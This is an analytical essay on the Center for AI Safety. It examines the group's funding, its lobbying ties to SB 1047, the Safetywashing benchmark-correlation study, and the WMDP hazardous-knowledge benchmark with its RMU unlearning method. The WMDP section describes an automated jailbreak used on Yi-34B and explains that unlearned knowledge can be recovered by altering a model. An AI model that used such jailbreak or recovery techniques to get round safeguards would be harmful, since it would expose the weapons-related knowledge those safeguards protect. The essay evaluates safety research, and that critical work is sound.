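Critics raised the question of CAIS's donors before they raised its lobbying. In its July 2023 article, VentureBeat reported that CAIS got over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which advises Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Both belong to the world of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reason how to do the most good. Many of its members rank extinction from AI among the most urgent problems. Cho told the site that the movement was "actually driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across the board.)

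The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the money CAIS received from FTX, which lawyers for the bankrupt exchange made public three months later. But correcting the figure helps the critics, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the two sources of CAIS's early money shared a view of AI.

Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms AI does to marginalized groups, made a broader version of the argument in *Wired* in 2022. She wrote that money from effective altruists and other rich donors "has shaped the field of AI and its priorities". She did not discuss any CAIS result.

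Donors can have this effect without asking for a particular result. They give to people who already share their worries, those people hire others, and a group that expects to find little danger never gets started. For example, the title of Manifold for Charity's grant to CAIS, "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs", presupposes that the models hold such knowledge and that it is worth removing, although WMDP was meant in part to measure whether they hold it.

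Hendrycks has said that he was never an adherent of effective altruism and that AI safety "can, and does, stand apart" from it. VentureBeat pointed out that he became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a careers program linked to the movement. CAIS's funding matters more here than how he describes himself, and most of its traceable grant money came from Good Ventures.

Kevin Bass (2026) gave the argument a new form in a post on X on September 14, pointing out that the foundation Good Ventures owned shares in Anthropic. He put their value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, which he said was most of the foundation's portfolio. Groups that depend on its grants would therefore have more money if Anthropic did well. Bass named METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.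 He overstated the link when he wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", since a grant from a shareholder is not a salary from the company. But Stan (2026), who was outside the dispute, had noticed the same dependence ten days earlier, reporting in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money for safety groups depended on the stock-market listings of AI companies.

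Bass did not mention CAIS, but his reasoning should apply to it, since Good Ventures is its largest known donor. By that reasoning, CAIS would go easy on Anthropic. Instead, it attacked the company just before its shares went on sale, when bad publicity could hurt their price most.

A day after that attack, CAIS's magazine AI Frontiers ran Connor Williams's essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams wants AI development stopped, and he thinks the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies to do it. A magazine that CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits thus published a version of the funders argument against the movement behind much of CAIS's money. That is some evidence of independence from the donors' financial interests, but not evidence against the older complaint, because Williams and the donors agree that AI is extremely dangerous.

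### The backlash of 2026

Bass's post was part of a wider attack on AI safety groups that began that September. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in alarm over the technology, and his posts about it drew more than 170 million views. A week later Ben Goertzel, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), called the episode part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by an "organized ideological group", though he granted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, so he also has a stake in the dispute.

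The Trump administration also criticized effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a post in which the Pentagon demanded "Americanism, not effective altruism", and quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration had its own reasons. It wanted to avoid regulation for fear of losing ground to China, and a slowdown in AI could have hurt a stock market that depended on AI companies.

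None of this named CAIS, but it affected CAIS more than most. Its new Frontier Security Institute is supposed to brief the Pentagon, where a senior official had just denounced effective altruism, the movement its main donors belong to. That gave CAIS a practical reason to keep its distance from the movement, whatever Hendrycks believes.

In late October, Justin Wang tried to document the campaign in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper the *Stanford Review* (Wang 2026). Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article focused on two nonprofits that had helped organize an open letter from AI company employees in July. They were Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), the Action Fund's partner on SB 1047, and Guidelight, which Steven Adler helps to lead.

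Wang shows that many of these people know each other and share donors. His evidence of a plan is weaker. He cites old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, past jobs and political donations. For example, he notes that one of Guidelight's leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. But that director worked there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed in 2022.

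Tyler Johnston asked the same question about the accusers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts pushing the story of a safety conspiracy, and sorted their posts by nine lines of attack. Posts in each category spiked right after Coxon resigned. Much of the posting and reposting came from an overlapping group of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political organizations. Among them were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums).

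Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the story, so his sample can't show how common industry ties are among skeptics in general. A sudden spike could also come from many people reacting to the same news. He is on the safety side of the argument, but he concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, and that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry. He does show that people with money at stake helped spread the accusation.

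The critics of 2024 had financial interests too. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Marc Andreessen, who opposed SB 1047, runs Andreessen Horowitz, which has large AI holdings. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also opposed the bill, had an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future later raised more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

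By October 2026 the money was less one-sided. Leading the Future had just reported a quarter with no new donations, and political committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds. Some of their money also comes from industry. Wang reports that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a group that funds one of these committees. CAIS depends on donors who think AI is dangerous, and its influence grows when more people agree with them.

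CAIS's interests do not make its scores wrong, just as Solana's job at an investment firm did not make Gorrell wrong about Shade. The attacks Johnston describes have little to do with the scores. The critics call effective altruism a "doomer cult", link AI safety to the "woke left", attack METR, or argue that existing liability law is enough.

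## The case that the research should be judged on its own

CAIS's defenders can answer the critics with two arguments. The first is that anyone can check a result published with its data, so the researchers' politics are irrelevant. The second is that people who see a danger should press for a remedy, and that a separate lobbying organization is the open way to do it. Accepting one argument doesn't require accepting the other, so someone could trust every number CAIS has published and still dislike the lobbying.

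### Checking the answers

The argument from openness rests on three premises:

1. CAIS publishes enough of its data and code for outsiders to repeat the work.
2. Someone with the skill and motive to check a result will do so before anyone acts on it.
3. If the authors' beliefs have distorted the work, the check will reveal it.

If all three hold, readers don't need to know what the authors lobby for.

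CAIS's researchers have asked their own field for something similar. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that work by famous safety researchers counts as safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary work on making models more capable. They wanted research judged by measurement instead of reputation. Their own paper is a good test of this approach. They released the code, and Hendrycks, who conceived the study, made all the major decisions about its framing.

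### The "Safetywashing" study

The study examined whether AI safety tests actually measure how capable a model is in general. If they do, a company can raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The study's term for this is safetywashing.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, so each model's result on it could serve as a single capabilities score.

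The last step was to rank the models by capability, rank them again by each safety test, and compare the two orders. A correlation of 100% means the orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called anything under 40% low. For comparison, they noted that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Benchmark | Aim | Made by | Correlation with capability |
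|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizing confusing photographs | Hendrycks and others, before CAIS | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | Others | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | Hendrycks and others, before CAIS | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Others | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | Others | 78.7% |
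| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | Others | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Others | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, with automated attacks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | CAIS and others | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | CAIS and others | −49.9% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | CAIS and others | −87.5% |

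Ren and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS that year. Around half of the safety benchmarks in it correlated closely with capability. ImageNet-A tests vision models, so its figure is a comparison with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test.

"Safetywashing" scores every test so that a higher number means a safer model, which for WMDP meant reversing the score. Without the reversal, WMDP's correlation with capabilities is plus 87.5%, about the same as for QuALITY, which the paper dismisses as a capabilities test offering little insight of its own. By the same reasoning, a WMDP score tells you little about a model beyond how capable it is. The paper instead takes the correlation as a sign that the potential for weaponization "increases significantly" as models improve. It is right that nobody could use WMDP for safetywashing, because a more capable model gets a worse safety score.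 But it treats the same pattern as redundancy in QuALITY and as growing danger in WMDP, the center's own benchmark.

Ren and colleagues also took their definition of weaponization partly from SB 1047. They posted the paper on July 31, 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, and cited it as "state legislation" without mentioning there that CAIS's lobbying partner, the Action Fund, was a co-sponsor. This did not change any score, since WMDP's questions already existed, but it means a CAIS paper used the Action Fund's bill to help define the danger it was discussing. Readers can learn this from the references but not by rerunning the code.

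Outsiders checked the paper in the comments under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary its authors posted online. One reader asked about the term "slope", which appeared in a diagram but was never defined in the methods. An author agreed that the argument would have been clearer in terms of how much scores vary between models. Another reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation might reflect the history of AI more than anything about the test. Someone could also lower a correlation by picking models with a lot of safety training. An author accepted that the correlations depend on the choice of models and defended them as a "practical starting point".

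This is how open science is supposed to work, and it supports the second premise. But both readers looked for faults in the method, and neither raised the interpretation of WMDP or the borrowed definition. The authors' politics were more likely to affect the interpretation than the method.

Checking research also takes time, and a legislature may act before outsiders have finished. CAIS released WMDP on March 5, 2024, four weeks before the Senate committee's hearing on SB 1047. If the committee's staff had relied on WMDP, outsiders would have had little chance to find its faults first.

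### Criticizing allies

The study shows that CAIS will criticize people on its own side. It attacks work on "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, as an approach that had caught on among "effective altruist AI researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic". It calls alignment theory, the abstract reasoning that had set many of the field's priorities, "a counterproductive paradigm". It also suggests that some researchers present ordinary AI work as safety work to please grantmakers, although CAIS itself was funded largely by grants.

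Some of this required little sacrifice from CAIS. The researchers it criticized also competed with it for money and attention. The two Hendrycks datasets that did badly were four and five years old, while WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and the HarmBench attacks all did well. The dispute was over which safety research to do, and nobody at CAIS was telling its allies that they had overestimated the danger.

The same is true of Hendrycks's later attacks. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. This was a much harsher criticism of former allies, but it still gave readers another reason to fear AI. A result that made AI look less dangerous would be better evidence of independence.

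### Choosing the questions

"Safetywashing" reports that larger models were better at recognizing moral considerations and avoiding common misconceptions. The paper treats this as a reason to work on something else, because companies would make those improvements anyway.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says on its research page, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, that it does not pursue research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, in Hendrycks's textbook, similarly advises safety researchers to watch for ways their work might speed up AI. A more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack. Some safety researchers think it would be a mistake to avoid all such work, since training models on human feedback, for example, can make them both safer and more useful.

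The rule is a sensible way to spend limited money, but it skews the results because it removes problems that shrink as models improve and keeps those that persist or get worse. This gives lawmakers a one-sided view that open data can't correct, though outsiders can see the cause from the published rule and list of papers.

The list also shows that the rule is narrower than it sounds. The Center for AI Safety labels three of its tests, including HLE, "capability benchmarks", and the rule does not forbid them. Yet Ren and colleagues wrote that a benchmark sets up an implicit competition among developers. A hard test of expert knowledge could therefore encourage companies to build more capable models, which is what the rule is meant to avoid. However, CAIS also studies subjects well outside what the Action Fund would need for a bill, including moral reasoning and whether AI systems behave as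 though they had wellbeing.

Ren and colleagues warned of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. They also found two quite different measures that were both called calibration, which means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One of them, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the other measure, which leaves out the second term.

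CAIS's paper titles should also be judged against the evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, published in May 2026, addresses a bias that, according to its summary, shows up as inconsistencies between a model's answers on political topics. "Manipulation" is a strong word for that. Researchers can read the paper and decide whether the evidence supports the word, but legislators may hear only the title.

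A dataset can't reveal a study that CAIS chose not to run, so other people have to run it. CAIS's defenders fairly point out that it has no monopoly on AI research. The large AI companies have far more money and a strong incentive to publish reassuring results if they can get them.

### A duty to press for a remedy

Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund argued for lobbying in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He called AI safety a "collective action problem". A company that slows down to invest in safety may fall behind one that doesn't, so companies left to themselves will choose speed and profit. Calvin concluded that the government had to step in, and that waiting for a catastrophe would probably produce a cruder law. Hendrycks also blames competition. If they are right, more research won't be enough, because a company could believe all of it and still put speed first, and people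 who understand this would have good reason to seek a law.

Calvin traced SB 1047's three categories of risk to President Biden's executive order on AI, and its duties to promises that companies had already made to governments. He did not rest the bill on anything CAIS had measured, so the argument for it could hold even if WMDP turned out to be worthless. But the Action Fund wanted a law that would make companies look for hazards, which doesn't fit the picture of scientists who discover a hazard and feel bound to report it.

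Calvin again presented the lobbying as a response to Wiener's request. He said the Action Fund and its partners had put "technical meat on the bones" of an outline Wiener had already published, while Wiener stayed "very deeply in the details". Calvin debated Dean Ball, a prominent critic, in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, an outsider sympathetic to the bill, said the original version had seemed "a genuinely good faith effort" to put the burden on the leading developers.

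A duty to seek some remedy doesn't determine which remedy to seek. Calvin called SB 1047 modest because it had no licensing, no strict liability and no testing by the government. Two years later Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink on the same panel, replied that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he was right depends on how governments could police computing and what powers they would need. CAIS's benchmarks don't test this, and skill at designing them doesn't make Hendrycks an authority on it.

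The other half of the argument is that a separate organization makes the lobbying open. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Calvin, the host introduced the Action Fund as CAIS's "advocacy affiliate", so listeners knew whom he worked for, but not who funded the group.

The fund has been less careful to keep its name off the science. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's media page lists a March 2024 story about a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from AI systems directly above a February story about the unveiling of SB 1047. It also lists a 2023 story about researchers learning to read and control AI systems' "minds". Visitors could easily mistake the experiments for the lobbying organization's own work, which undermines the separation between the two bodies if it is meant to help people tell research from lobbying.

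### Keeping the roles apart

Someone can value CAIS's research and want AI safety to have lobbyists, but still not want the same people to do both. Similar concerns have made some AI safety funders wary of lobbying in general. A failed campaign can make the subject partisan or leave a bad law in place, whereas a failed study usually just wastes money. CAIS's campaigns could also damage its research, since anyone who dislikes a bill has a reason to distrust a benchmark from an organization with the same name and president as the group lobbying for that bill.

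The Action Fund can cite other groups instead of CAIS, as it did when it cited METR's warning in its letter to the Senate committee. Senators could take that warning as the view of an outside group, which they could not have done with a CAIS study.

The usual reply is that the field had plenty of researchers but very few people to explain their work to legislators. Staff at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. They also thought the average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. They were not neutral, since their group had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and then closed for lack of money. But if the estimates are even roughly right, publishing a paper and hoping that Congress would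 notice was unlikely to work.

A shortage of advocates is a reason to hire more of them, but it doesn't justify putting a research director in charge. The Center for AI Policy's failure is a better argument for combining the roles, because the group hired too quickly and ended up short of technical expertise, which CAIS had and Wiener needed. Still, researchers can share their expertise without running a lobbying organization. They can testify, and under US tax law a charity can give a legislative committee technical advice at the committee's written request without it counting as lobbying.

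The shortage was also worse in 2023, when the Action Fund began, than it is now that AI safety has well-funded political committees. CAIS now has less need to do both research and lobbying, but it is moving further into policy with its new institute in Washington.

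## WMDP: does the hazardous-knowledge dataset measure danger?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the CAIS publication closest to the subject of SB 1047. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. CAIS released it in March 2024, a month after Senator Wiener introduced the bill, with a method for removing this knowledge from models. WMDP is a likely place to look for evidence that the Action Fund's politics damaged CAIS's science.

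### Writing the questions

AI companies kept their tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers had little to work with, but a public test could help people who want to cause harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to solve this by asking about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* describes the questions as "precursors, neighbors, and emulations" of hazardous information. A precursor is something a weapon-maker would have to learn first, such as a genetic technique that many harmless laboratories also use. The test is called a proxy because a model that answers many of these questions correctly can probably answer some dangerous ones too.

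The experts began with threat models, which set out the stages of an attack and what an attacker would need to know at each one. In chemistry, the stages run from getting the ingredients to using the weapon. They then wrote questions for each stage, and specialists removed any they thought too sensitive. Two other experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

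| Field | Questions | GPT-4's score at launch | Did the authors try to remove the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 1,270 | 82% | Yes |
| Computer security | about 1,990 | 52% | Yes |
| Chemistry | 408 | 60% | No |

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was tested on the first version of WMDP, which had 4,157 questions. The authors later cut it to 3,668. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to a model's other abilities. According to TIME, they also left it out because they thought chemical knowledge could do less harm.

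CAIS and Scale AI paid the experts about $200,000. The paper has more than 50 authors, including CAIS and Scale staff, university computer scientists and biosecurity researchers such as Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Its two lead authors were students at Berkeley. Hendrycks and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, are listed last, as senior researchers usually are.

### Making a model forget

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and users who find the right trick can still get it out. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues first called their method CUT, then revised it and renamed it RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer.

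1. The researchers gather two sets of text. The "forget" set contains the biology papers behind the questions, and passages on hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The "retain" set is ordinary Wikipedia text.
2. They pick a random direction for the activations and keep it fixed.
3. They train the model so that when it reads forget text, its activations at a chosen layer move towards a large multiple of that direction. The later layers then receive a strong signal that means nothing.
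4. In the same training run, they penalize any change in the activations when the model reads retain text.

The training minimizes a single quantity:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations and the random target. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations and those of the original model, and α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The researchers changed only three layers and never trained the model on the WMDP questions themselves.

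The researchers tested RMU on three models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Each cell gives the score before and after RMU. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
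| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Guessing yields 25%, so the models lost most of their advantage over chance but very little general knowledge. Earlier methods did much worse. The one that lowered Zephyr's biology score the most reduced it only to 43.8%, and it badly damaged the model's conversational ability, lowering its MT-Bench score to 1.43.

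The MMLU average understates some of the damage, because it covers 57 subjects and barely moves when a model loses one. With the first version of the method, Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, and Yi-34B's score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. A hospital virologist or a network defender would notice losses like these. Li and colleagues reported the problem themselves and said the method "unlearns too much". When they tried to remove knowledge of law, Zephyr's score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%.

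The researchers also tested whether unlearning had actually removed the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. They then tried an automated jailbreak of the kind CAIS had helped develop in 2023. It got answers out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak test is weak evidence because it used only two prompts, one from biology and one from computer security.

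"The WMDP Benchmark" acknowledges that RMU, its unlearning method, changes only three layers of a model and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Someone able to alter the model can often recover the unlearned knowledge, and CAIS said at the launch that the method "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". It is therefore most useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

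### Knowledge and the ability to do harm

The main objection to WMDP is that answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon, which also requires equipment, materials, practical skill and troubleshooting failed experiments. TIME raised this on the day of the launch, noting that GPT-4 had scored 82% in biology even though recent research suggested it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

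Li and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argued that knowledge still matters even if equipment is the bottleneck, because automated laboratories and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get. Some knowledge also helps people get around practical obstacles, and an attacker who knows about more dangerous agents can do more damage. These are good reasons to care what a malicious person knows, but they don't show that the person could learn anything from a model that they couldn't find in a library. Many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers, so much of what it counts as hazardous was already public.

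Settling the matter would require comparing how people perform on a realistic task with and without a model's help. WMDP can't replace that comparison, and the WMDP paper doesn't claim it can. The paper's limitations section says that the questions don't test whether a model would be useful to someone during an attack, and that a model could do well by memorizing facts.

Wang told TIME that WMDP was better for showing that a model was safe than for showing that it was dangerous, since a low enough score meant a model was "very likely" safe. That is plausible for a model that never learned the material, but riskier for one that has been through unlearning. As Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in the same article, it is easy to test whether a model can answer questions, but harder to find out whether the information has truly gone. The paper is closer to Bogen's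 view, and warns that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety".

The finding about GPT-4 is now old, and AI companies have since become more worried about their own models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects some of their warnings. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google thought one of its models might reach the company's warning level within months. These warnings make the danger that worried CAIS in 2024 look more realistic. They don't make WMDP a better measure of that danger, because they concern how much a model could help a person, which a WMDP score leaves out.

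### Getting the answer without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also found that someone could score 46% on the biology section by always picking the longest answer, without knowing any biology or reading the questions. The question writers had probably taken more care over the correct answers and made them longer.

The team then showed three language models only the answer options, without the questions. All three still picked the right answer to 405 of the biology questions, or 32%. With random guessing, all three would have been right on about 20. WMDP had been public for over a year by then, so some of the models may have memorized answers from their training data. But answering from memory wouldn't require understanding the biology either.

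GPT-4 scored 82%, far more than it could have by always picking the longest answer, so it must have known much of the material. But a small model's score can be nearly meaningless. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models until they reached about 50% on the biology section, only four points more than they would have scored by always picking the longest answer.

The fault also makes the unlearning results harder to interpret. CAIS said its method made models "behave like novices", but Yi-34B's score fell from 75% to 31%, while a novice who picked the longest answers would score 46%. Some of the drop may therefore have come from losing the ability to spot likely answers, as well as from losing knowledge.

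A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had another AI rewrite thousands of biology papers to make them false, then trained models on the results, hoping to confuse the models about the dangerous topics. The models' scores often went up. The researchers suspected that the false papers had made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit patterns in the answers.

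The computer security section shows signs of the same weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 28 questions to see why a model's score sometimes recovers after unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 questions on which the score recovered, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the recovery may come from the model getting better at guessing rather than from hazardous knowledge returning.

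*SHRED* (2026), another paper on unlearning, reports a different problem with the texts that CAIS supplies for unlearning. It searched them for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security ones, and many of those matches were coincidences. A method could therefore remove everything in the supplied texts and still leave a model able to answer many of the questions. The gap between the fields is unsurprising because the biology texts are the papers behind the questions, whereas the security texts came from a keyword search of GitHub. The word search is also crude, because it misses answers made up of numbers or short words.

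Shortcuts raise scores and so exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge a model has, while none of these faults consistently makes models look safer than they are. A critic of CAIS would expect exaggeration, but careless answer-writing is a more likely cause than a wish to frighten legislators, since it is common even in multiple-choice tests with no political importance. An inflated baseline also undermines CAIS's own use of the test, which is to measure what unlearning removes.

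O'Brien and colleagues repaired the biology section in *Deep Ignorance*. They kept the 868 questions that their three models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which a model rates each answer separately, so that it can't compare their lengths. Defenders of open research say this is what should happen, but the repair was slow. The paper came out 17 months after WMDP and almost a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although it described the weakness as already known.

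### The intended audience

WMDP was intended from the start to influence policy in Washington. According to the project's page on Manifund, a website where selected people give away other donors' money, the researchers planned to share their results with NIST, the federal agency that writes technical standards. President Biden had just asked NIST, in his October 2023 order on AI, to help develop standards for powerful models. Hendrycks made the grant partly because, he wrote, research now had "a much higher likelihood of helping shape regulation". He also wanted the work done quickly.

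The researchers had asked for $280,000 to pay the consultants and contractors who would build the dataset, but only $190,000 was left in the fund. Hendrycks, who was giving the money, would also advise the project and co-author its paper, as he disclosed on the page. He was therefore both judging whether the test was needed and helping to design it. A funder with no part in the project might have asked harder questions about what a multiple-choice test could prove.

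In an appendix to the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues suggested using the benchmark as a "risk marker", so that a model scoring above some threshold would get a fuller examination, perhaps by biosecurity experts. This is reasonable as a first filter, but the threshold would be hard to set on a test where the longest answer is right nearly half the time. It would also mostly pick out generally capable models, because WMDP scores closely follow general ability.

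People who worked for the lobbying organization, or soon would, contributed to the research, though readers would have to know their names to notice. The WMDP paper thanks Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel during the SB 1047 campaign, for "assistance and feedback". It also thanks an Anthony M. Barrett, presumably the man who became the Action Fund's treasurer in December 2023. Neither is an author, and their contributions aren't described. They may have helped with the policy passages or simply read a draft.

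WMDP seems to have played no part in the public campaign for California's SB 1047. CAIS didn't mention the bill in the newsletter that launched the dataset, and WMDP doesn't appear in the Senate staff's analysis or in the co-sponsors' release after the veto. Someone may have brought it up in a private meeting.

That is surprising, because the bill's opponents were asking for evidence. In August 2024 the House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to Wiener in which they said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties or create weapons. In another letter, to the speaker of the California Assembly, they called the benchmarks and evaluations the bill would need "significantly underdeveloped". WMDP was the obvious reply for the Action Fund, but it would have been a poor one, because it measured models' knowledge and the Democrats were asking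 about harm. O'Brien and colleagues' later findings on its biology section suggest that the Democrats were right about the state of the benchmarks.

The letter to Wiener also objected to how the bill treated open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Critics of such rules often say people exaggerate the danger of these models, and WMDP gives them some grounds for complaint. It counts public knowledge as hazardous, and CAIS presented it with a remedy that works only for models whose weights a company keeps private, so a reader could easily conclude that open models are the problem.

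WMDP has also helped the defenders of open models. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology papers to build a filter that removed similar material before training. Models trained on the remaining data resisted later tampering far better than models with earlier safeguards, with no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. Even so, filtering gives developers a way to release open models with less risk, and researchers needed something like WMDP to find it.

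Criticism of WMDP's questions and criticism of CAIS's lobbying seem to have been largely separate. O'Brien and colleagues based their objections on answer lengths and test scores, while Gorrell attacked the lobbying without discussing the dataset. No prominent critic appears to have argued that WMDP was wrong because CAIS had a lobbying partner.

The authors have kept adjusting *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to the politics of the day. In the version published in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, the first sentence cites the Biden White House's executive order. In the version they posted in November 2026, the same sentence makes the same claim about the danger but cites the Trump White House's AI Action Plan. The change doesn't affect the data, but it shows that the authors still want policymakers to read the paper.

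### Who uses it

ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted the WMDP paper in 2024. Its reviewers were better placed to judge the unlearning method than to judge whether answering questions about viruses is a good proxy for being able to help make a weapon.

WMDP soon became a standard test for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues, who included staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, listed its faults but called it widely used. Researchers were still using it in 2026. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new unlearning method on WMDP and two other benchmarks, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses WMDP's biology and computer security sections to test whether forgetting lasts through a longer conversation.

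People who use WMDP don't always describe it as carefully as its creators did. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that WMDP doesn't directly test whether a model can help with a biological attack. But the University of Oxford titled its public summary of their work *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), although the models had only answered questions. Oxford had no bill to promote, so test scores can be presented as claims about danger even when no lobbying is involved.

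Researchers had practical reasons to adopt WMDP. It was free, it came with code and texts for making models forget, and once a few groups had used it, others needed it to compare their results. They did not have to believe that it measured danger, because unlearning can be tested on any knowledge that a model has and can lose. Li and colleagues released materials for unlearning economics, law and physics for the same purpose.

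## Humanity's Last Exam and other tests: do the results lean towards alarm?

WMDP made models look more knowledgeable about weapons than they were, but one flawed dataset doesn't show a pattern. If CAIS's politics had biased its research, its other results should also err towards alarm, and two of its best-known tests at first made AI look weak. Critics have a much better example in a study of the values of language models.

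### An exam written for models to fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, each with a short answer that a computer can mark. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) because MMLU, Hendrycks's 2020 test, could no longer be used to distinguish the leading models, which were already scoring over 90% on it.

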